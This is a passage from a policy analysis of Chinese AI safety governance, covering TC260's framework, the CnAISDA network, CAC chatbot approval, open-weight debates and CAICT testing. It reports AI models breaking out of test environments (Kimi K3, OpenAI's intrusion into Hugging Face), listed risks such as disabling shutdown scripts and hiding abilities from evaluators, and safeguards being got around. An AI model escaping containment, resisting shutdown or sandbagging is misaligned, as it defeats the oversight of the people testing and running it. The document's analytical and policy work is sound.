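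| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Leader's speech | Officials, as political direction |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Commentary in a party journal | Nobody |

A company does not break the law by ignoring a speech or a party decision, but guidance can still affect it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on China Central Television's current affairs programme *News 1+1* (2026) that regulators can measure a company against version 3.0 even though it is not mandatory. A developer that needs the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot therefore has good reason to take it into account.

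### From phrases to rules

Sceptics reply that official Chinese texts list many risks. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 in version 2.0 and asked how the party ranks them, since control of political content had until then been the main driver of binding AI rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that researchers at a state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. The incidents of summer 2026 came later and may have changed their estimate.

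In China, statements from the leadership often come before rules, which is the best answer to sceptics who dismiss such statements as rhetoric. In December 2020 the Central Committee published a plan for building a law-based society that called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC's binding regulation on algorithms took effect 15 months later, in March 2022, and the one on deepfakes after 25 months, in January 2023.

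This precedent is helpful but not conclusive. The 2020 plan called for rules on two named technologies, whereas the Third Plenum's phrase about oversight was so broad that many measures could satisfy it. Algorithms and deepfakes also affect what the public sees and believes, which the party already had strong reasons to control. By early December 2026, 29 months had passed since the Third Plenum without a binding rule aimed at loss of control, though it had been less than five months since Xi's speech, in which he named the danger himself.

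The framework has already led to standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework is meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 publishes it in both Chinese and English, but releases it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and Chinese standards bodies act on it. The framework differs from CnAISDA in this respect.

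However, China's AI standards have tended to leave out the most alarming risks described in its frameworks. The first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, address current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. TC260 moved quickly on emergency response, issuing practice guidelines for classifying and handling AI security incidents five months after the Politburo asked for it. But the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. An AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new duties for developers.

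Agents may be an exception to this pattern. It is easier to write a standard for a risk that a company can observe in its own product than for a future struggle for power between humans and machines. TC260's 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The May guidelines contain similar measures. Rules made for ordinary business reasons could therefore also reduce the chance of a serious loss of control.

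In 2025 Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, offered a less hopeful reading of the yearly framework, suggesting that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. On that reading, the framework partly replaces regulation. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre named urgent gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on", 2026). He did not mention models that resist shutdown.

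Some of the language also serves as criticism of the United States. Zhong Yan presented the OpenAI incident as proof that the American approach, which he called market-led and inattentive to safety, could let AI get out of control. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials can sincerely fear loss of control and also use it to criticize a rival. But warnings about American models give little indication of what Beijing would demand of Chinese ones.

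### How to tell whether the rules are coming

If this view is right, the standards that follow version 3.0 should include tests for the behaviour that version describes, such as disabling a shutdown script, hiding abilities from an evaluator or breaking out of a test environment. If they don't, that would count heavily against the view, because TC260 has itself listed reported cases and can no longer treat these risks as speculative.

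A binding rule should also arrive within a reasonable time. If a rule prompted by Xi's speech took as long as the algorithm regulation, it would be in force by about October 2027, or by August 2028 if it took as long as the deepfake regulation. It could be part of the planned AI law or a new section in the CAC's security assessment, but it would have to cover more than the content of an agent's messages.

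The hardest test of this view is how Chinese regulators respond to an incident involving a Chinese developer. One such incident occurred in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. If China's leaders take loss of control seriously, they should want regulators to investigate such cases, require changes from the company and publish at least some of what they learn. If regulators react strongly only when the model is American, the sceptics' explanation will be more convincing.

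## The view that development and open models are themselves part of safety

Chinese officials, state media and many developers reject the assumption, shared by both views above, that growth and safety conflict. They argue that a country that falls behind in AI is less safe because it must rely on other countries' systems, so building better models is part of security. They add that open-weight models let people everywhere examine the technology and use it to defend themselves, and that a slowdown designed by the leading American companies would mainly protect those companies' lead.

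### Development and security together

The official formula is to "coordinate" development and security (统筹发展和安全), or to give them equal weight (发展和安全并重). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) connects it to Xi's 2014 statement that security rests on development and that a country cannot develop unless it is secure. The 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to equal emphasis on the two. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, asks other countries to adopt the same principle, and China (2025) has since submitted the initiative to a United Nations commission.

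In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said in Chinese that China had always given development and security equal weight. The official English version drops the equal weighting and has him say that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". English readers will take the line as a promise about safety, while Chinese officials will also see an instruction to keep developing. Xi went on to compare AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

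Many Western proposals would let a developer continue until a model reaches a specified level of danger, at which point the developer must stop or add protections. Under the Chinese formula, officials weigh the risks of having a model against the risks of not having it. If a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in software, they would consider how dangerous that ability is, but also what Chinese banks and power companies would lose if their own security teams had to wait for such a tool while foreign attackers did not.

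The formula allows for limits. Webster thinks there should be some level of risk at which Beijing would step in. He also thinks the government has not yet decided how to strike the balance. Until it does, officials can cite the formula either to approve or to block the same release.

### Why falling behind counts as a danger

China's official concept of national security includes sovereignty and development, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Dependence on a foreign model is therefore a security problem even if the model behaves perfectly, because data leaves the country, Chinese regulators cannot oversee the system, and the supplier can cut off service at any time. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its owner could still cut off access. A ministry, bank or army that holds a model's weights can run the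 model offline and adapt it to classified data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a May 2026 roundtable held by a court under the Supreme People's Court.

Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, traces this concern to the American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE in 2018. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

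The gap in resources is still wide. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also cite figures for spending on AI in 2025, which came to $350 billion or more at America's four biggest technology groups and to under $40 billion in total at comparable Chinese ones. Open release makes up for some of this, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to the published weights. The chipmakers need this help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

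The fear of being cut off is reasonable, given that the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. This concern about sovereignty is a reason to have capable domestic models with open weights. But a ministry that needs a model it can run offline does not need the best one in the world, so the claim that China must reach the frontier as fast as possible requires a further argument about military or economic rivalry.

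### A slowdown on the leaders' terms

State media apply similar reasoning to calls for a slower pace. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the call to a wish to maintain "market dominance". It pointed out that the American companies were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the same charge in its headline. In June, a research centre at Fudan University, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), had already noted that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it proposed a pause. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) attributes the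 American case for closed models to fear of competition.

The argument does not depend entirely on motives. If every developer paused at once, the leading companies would keep their lead and the customers it brings. If they also wrote the tests for ending the pause, they could decide when their rivals resumed. Xi made the diplomatic version of this point in Shanghai, where he urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others".

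All this shows that some companies would gain from a slowdown, but they could still be right about the danger and the need for a pause. Market leaders are also not the only ones asking for one. Zeng Yi, who has no American lead to protect, has backed a pause since 2023.

### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative to a slowdown is to spread the technology and write rules with the countries that receive it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, sets out this approach. Most of its 13 points are about development: infrastructure, data, the use of AI in industry and public services, and help for poorer countries.

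The tenth point, on safety, calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models, management by level of risk, and sharing information about threats. The twelfth proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, but lists them as help for developing countries. The fifth supports cross-border open-source communities and safety guidelines for them. It also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", wording that leaves Beijing room to treat some models as too sensitive to share.

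The plan has no deadlines and does not define an unacceptable risk. In its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), Concordia AI welcomed the plan's detailed safety proposals but noted that it was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no government body had publicly taken charge of it. The NDRC and other departments issued a second plan in July 2026. It covers eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

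The main institutional result is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

The agreement gives WAICO a safety aim but little safety work to do. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is to promote cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC is a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which have joined WAICO. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions"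 as an objective, but the main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open source. Shared standards could one day include safety tests, but neither account mentions a power to test a model, inspect a developer or investigate an accident.

Xi also made promises about access at the conference. He promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In August, Thome wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) that little was known about WAICO or how it would fit into China's wider plans.

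Supporters would answer that access is a matter of safety, because a country without its own AI has no say in how others control the technology. At a UN meeting in July, Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

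But access can also make countries dependent on China. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin welcomes a similar outcome. In an article that Cheung and Wang quote, he expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

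### Open weights as a defence

The Straits Times reported that Chinese developers promote open weights partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models and use them for defence. With open weights, outsiders can run any test without the company's permission, study the model's internal computations as it runs, and repeat the test a year later on the same version. The owner of a closed model can refuse access or change the model between tests.

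The favourite example of defence comes from the American company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, describes how staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading commercial models through the providers' services, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so the analysis did not send stolen credentials or other sensitive data outside the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

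The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident gives supporters of open weights a strong example. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, described it as involving an American model out of control, an American victim and a Chinese open model that helped with the defence.

Hugging Face itself drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its business includes hosting open models, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its account is specific and the advice is sensible. Providers of closed models could partly solve the problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted versions. Anthropic did something similar when it limited its Mythos model to organisations it trusted. But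 the victim of an attack would still have to send its data to another company and depend on that company's approval.

The case is weaker evidence that open weights make the world safer on balance, because one successful defence cannot show whether defenders or attackers gain more. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would process attack material that other models refused, which could also make it useful to attackers.

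### Objections and replies

Gu defended open weights on grounds of sovereignty, but at the same roundtable also raised the most obvious objection to them, which is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. After users have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them.

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang in July that this mattered little at current model sizes. The engineer argued that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for threats from states but weak for criminals, who may need only a few working copies, and for victims outside China. American and British government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the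 best American models in offensive hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

Chinese experts gave Webster a different reply. They said American companies would probably encounter any extraordinary danger from advanced AI first, because those companies are ahead, and officials in Beijing would then have time to block the next Chinese release. In August, Webster put the usual estimate of the lead at about six months. But this reply depends on China staying behind, which conflicts with the rest of the view, that China should catch up because being behind is dangerous. Much of the warning time may already have gone by October, when Moonshot's newest model roughly matched several leading American models on one index.

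Some Chinese scholars have a better answer: openness should depend on the danger. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and in principle nobody could openly release core technology that affects national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make parts of chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Both scholars would keep most models open, but they accept that openness can sometimes reduce safety.

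Critics also note how well the argument suits companies that win users by giving models away. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's success with R1 convinced Zhipu's leaders they could become famous through open release and still earn money from paid access. He said openness was also the only way into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" if you are Chinese.

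A policy can be both profitable and safe, and Zhipu's motives do not make GLM-5.2 less useful to Hugging Face. But if Chinese state media distrust Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interest, they should distrust Zhipu's reassurances for the same reason. It would be fairer to judge both companies by their evidence.

### If openness and safety clash

The two motives should lead to different conduct when a company's own tests show that a model would help attackers more than defenders. A company that values openness for safety would withhold the weights, or the dangerous abilities, even if it lost users. It would explain its findings, give defenders access in the meantime and publish the weights once the danger had passed. A company that values openness mainly as marketing would publish while it needed attention and close its models when selling access paid better, whatever the tests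 showed.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model is weak evidence of a safety motive. The company sells cloud services and so has commercial reasons to keep a model closed, which Webster thinks are the likeliest explanation. A start-up that depends on open releases to attract foreign customers would give up much more by holding a model back. If it delayed a release and cited a specific danger, that would be better evidence that it put safety first.

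State media have begun to prepare readers for such delays. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, who describes tighter release rules at several Chinese companies as "not an abandonment of open sourcing". One of these companies, MiniMax, said in December that it would offer some abilities of its new M4 model only to selected research institutions in China. This restriction fits the claim that safety can override openness, but it fits less well with the claim that open models let everyone defend themselves, because a foreign company in Hugging Face's position would not get those abilities.

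## What the national safety body can do, and who can test or refuse a model

MiniMax itself decided which of M4's abilities to hold back. CnAISDA could not have ordered it to, because it has no known legal authority over developers. It also does not test models. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but it judges chatbots mainly by their answers to users. Two CnAISDA members, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models for dangerous abilities, but neither can block a launch.

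### Rival bids for the role

By the summer of 2024, several Chinese groups wanted to become China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing that month said they would welcome a national institute. A group in Shanghai launched in July. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs and which works for the city, followed in September. Singer and colleagues found websites that purported to represent a Chinese institute before the government had publicly recognised one.

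The Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, which encouraged the bidders, but it did not commit to creating an institute. The official explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", and addressing these does not require a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities.

In September, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is what CnAISDA's Chinese name means. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) traced another website, with the same Chinese name but a different English one, to the same month. The site did not identify who was behind it. Zeng may have known of an early version of the plan that the government later backed, or CnAISDA's founders may have adopted a name already in use.

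Foreign researchers were also guessing. IAPS's October 2024 survey, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, highlighted BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and also listed CAICT, TC260 and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance among the most promising candidates. Of these, only TC260 stayed outside CnAISDA. TC260 writes the standards that companies must satisfy in practice.

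Meanwhile, the other institutes had formed an international network without China. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, and Chinese experts attended some sessions, but only as individuals. Observers suggested to DigiChina that China may have been absent because its bureaucracy moved too slowly, because the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or because Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

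### A network with a university's address

The government ended the contest without choosing a winner. CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT

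The new Beijing and Shanghai safety groups were not on the list, though Zeng takes part through the Academy of Sciences. CCID was a surprising inclusion because it has done little on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the "development" half of the safety association's name. The ministry that promotes the AI industry has two institutes among the eight members, CCID and CAICT, while the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may launch, has no institute among them.

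Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying all work at the university. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's main public spokesperson, although she did not appear on its website. In February 2025, DigiChina found that the site listed ten experts but no director, and that many of its links did not work.

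The association's legal status is still unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", and an NDRC official later confirmed this publicly, according to AI Frontiers. But DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be its sponsor. If so, its closest link to the state is with the agency that plans economic growth, rather than with the CAC, which approves AI services.

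A coalition lets its members keep their own staff, equipment and standing with different ministries, and gives foreigners one organisation to contact. But no member is responsible for finishing a test or required to accept another's findings. By October 2025 the coalition still had no dedicated staff or budget. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by mid-2025.

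### From Paris to a closed workshop

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to the summit, but the delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. More than 60 experts took part in the side event, including researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies. Xue told them the association would represent China in talks with other countries' institutes.

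Even the body's name was unsettled. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account of the event, puts "Development" before "Safety" in its title but reverses the order near the end.

CnAISDA's founding document called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also proposed that the international community be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. All of this would require someone to measure what the models can do, a task CnAISDA did not take on.

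That July, the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A year later, CnAISDA's work had become more technical. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) describes a closed workshop on testing and standards that CnAISDA held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, South Korea and India. Yao presented the Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for grading AI safety capability. The organisers promised further research on frontier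 safety evaluation and said the association would help develop standards.

This is closer to what a safety institute does than anything the association did in its first months. But the speakers presented their own institutions' work, and the participants were still discussing what role bodies like CnAISDA should have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, states that the network itself does not test or evaluate models.

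CnAISDA's leaders may have gained more influence outside the association than through it. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs, Wei Kai of CAICT, are both CnAISDA leaders. At the group's first meeting, Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks and to look for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Such proposals were made as diplomacy in Paris, and TC260 can write them into a Chinese standard.

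### How it compares with other institutes

Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations, so using a network does not in itself mean that a government lacks interest in safety. The Canadian government gave its institute C$50 million over five years. France's institute, INESIA, brings together public bodies that already had engineers and test facilities. The American institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025, is an office in the Commerce Department.

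| Power | Britain | United States | Canada | France | China (CnAISDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | No legal right | No legal right | No legal right |
| Own tests | Yes | Yes | Through research partners | Through member bodies | No, but some members test |
| Named results | Publishes some | Has published some | Limited | Limited | None |
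| Standards | Advises | Issues voluntary guidance | Advises | Through member bodies | Discusses them; members help to write them |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five institutes can stop a release. The British and American institutes, unlike CnAISDA, have staff to run tests and developers who give them access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI. Asia Society believes CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese laboratories, but sees nothing like the close contact between CAISI's testers and American developers.

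CAISI's position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Under that order, developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

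The American government can restrict a model through export controls, though CAISI itself has no such power. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, used them to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after the models' release, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had found a way around Mythos 5's safeguards.

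Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and China, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models usually cannot decide what happens to those models. The gap is wider in China because CnAISDA has no test results of its own to give officials, while CAISI in the US can examine a model before launch if the company agrees and pass its findings to officials who can act.

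Most leading Chinese developers publish weights that anyone can test, so the lack of a legal right of access matters less in China than it might appear from the table. Such a right would matter most in the weeks before release, when a developer could still fix the model or keep its weights private.

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The CAC has the power that CnAISDA lacks, at least over services for the Chinese public. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

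1. It establishes whether it must file. The 2023 rules on generative AI require this of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any general chatbot. A company whose app simply calls another company's approved model has a lighter registration to complete.
2. It assesses the model against TC260's standard. The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator.
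3. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its terms of service.
4. The provincial office reviews the material and can question the model itself. It then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the decision and lists approved services publicly.

The standard, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of requirements that TC260 published in early 2024. Under those requirements, assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer.

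A developer cannot pass by making the model refuse anything sensitive, because the assessors also ask harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. People must also check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable.

TC260's list of what the assessors look for contains 31 risks in five groups:

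| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine |

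Nearly all of this concerns the content of the training data or the answers, and the questions that a model must refuse come from the first two groups. Only some of the items are politically sensitive, and a foreign regulator would recognise many of the others. But none of the 31 items is about a model that designs a pathogen, breaks into a network or resists being shut down. An assessor could treat some requests for help with weapons as terrorism, but that would test whether the model refuses, not how much it could help a user who got around the refusal.

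The pass mark is also better suited to controlling content than to preventing catastrophes. If one answer in ten is rude or politically awkward, the company can filter the output and correct the model later, but one useful answer in ten would be far too many for someone making a biological weapon.

The CAC's leadership helps explain why its system developed this way. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, an arrangement that Asia Society says ties AI regulation directly to information control. More recently, the CAC has also flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to a September briefing by Concordia AI. The CAC could add both to the assessment without creating a new agency.

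A company that fails cannot lawfully offer the service to the Chinese public, but it can correct the model and apply again. The CAC may also order a company to suspend an approved service that later breaks the rules. This is a stronger power than any of the five safety institutes has. The CAC publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often or why it delays a model.

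### What the filing does not cover

A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file it with the regulator. This exemption suits a regulator concerned with public opinion, but a model can be dangerous before it has any public users. A developer might use it to write code or run experiments, and the model could escape its controls or attack other systems during a test.

A developer that uploads a model's weights to a foreign hosting site without running a chatbot in China has no service to file. Most large Chinese developers also run chatbots, so the CAC sees some version of their models. But the filing covers only the company's own service, not the copies that other people download and modify.

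Regulators may question a company privately about a new version, but the public registry leaves out most updates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a much more capable successor received a new assessment.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would bring together regulators, safety experts and companies. It would sort models into three tiers by how capable they are and how far they could spread. Writing in early 2026, they did not think open models urgently needed regulation, but they warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

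The Ministry of Commerce could close part of the gap through export controls. From June 2026 it led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. According to RANE, officials also discussed making leaks of Chinese model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. But the ministry's October proposal would automatically approve open-source technologies, so officials would have little occasion to examine an open model before its release.

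### What Chinese testers have found

CAICT does the most regular testing of any body connected to a ministry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark with the industry alliance AIIA in April 2024 and published new results every quarter. *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 review in ChinAI by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, found that two other prominent Chinese safety benchmarks had gone more than a year without new results. CAICT was still publishing, but the scope of its tests seemed to be shrinking. The first round had included questions about whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity, while the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations.

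In July 2025, CAICT graded how safely 15 open models write and handle code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

CAICT published the full results that November. People without expertise who asked the models to write malicious programs obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of more sophisticated prompts. They resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, according to Concordia AI.

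These tests measured a real danger, and CAICT reported that leading Chinese developers had a problem. But it anonymised most of the results, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes is its usual practice. A bank choosing between two of these models would learn that some were risky, but in most cases not which ones. Developers also had less reason to fix weaknesses that customers could not see. All 15 models were already public, so the tests could not have delayed a launch.

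CAICT's other work from 2025 mixed the two meanings of *anquan*. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It called this a "new type of content security risk", because a model can produce forbidden content in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke it. In its November report, CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluators focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

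In February 2026 CAICT widened its programme again with version 2.0 of its benchmark, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also covers agents and the use of AI in sectors such as energy and finance. This stated scope is close to what Western institutes study. The year's first results covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

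The rest of the programme for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. It included coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. Companies registered for tests planned for June and July, and CAICT offered them certificates. As with CAICT's earlier Fangsheng tests, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

MIIT is building another benchmark through a different institute. On 13 July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help design it (Chen, 2026). The companies will later have to pass the test. The plan has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's list for chatbots. If it is the same list, the project will mainly help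 companies meet existing rules. However, the centre said that current frameworks were inadequate, and its planned stress tests include attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Other Chinese testers look more directly at frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners created PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack realistic computer networks. None of the seven models they tested could get past defences such as web application firewalls, and they concluded in 2025 that the threat was not yet significant. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made that conclusion out of date. The benchmark is still useful because researchers can run it on newer models.

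Concordia AI runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks and does not need a ministry's permission to publish its findings. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. China therefore has people who can measure these dangers, but it has no rule under which a bad result leads to a decision about a model.

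Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### What foreign governments have found

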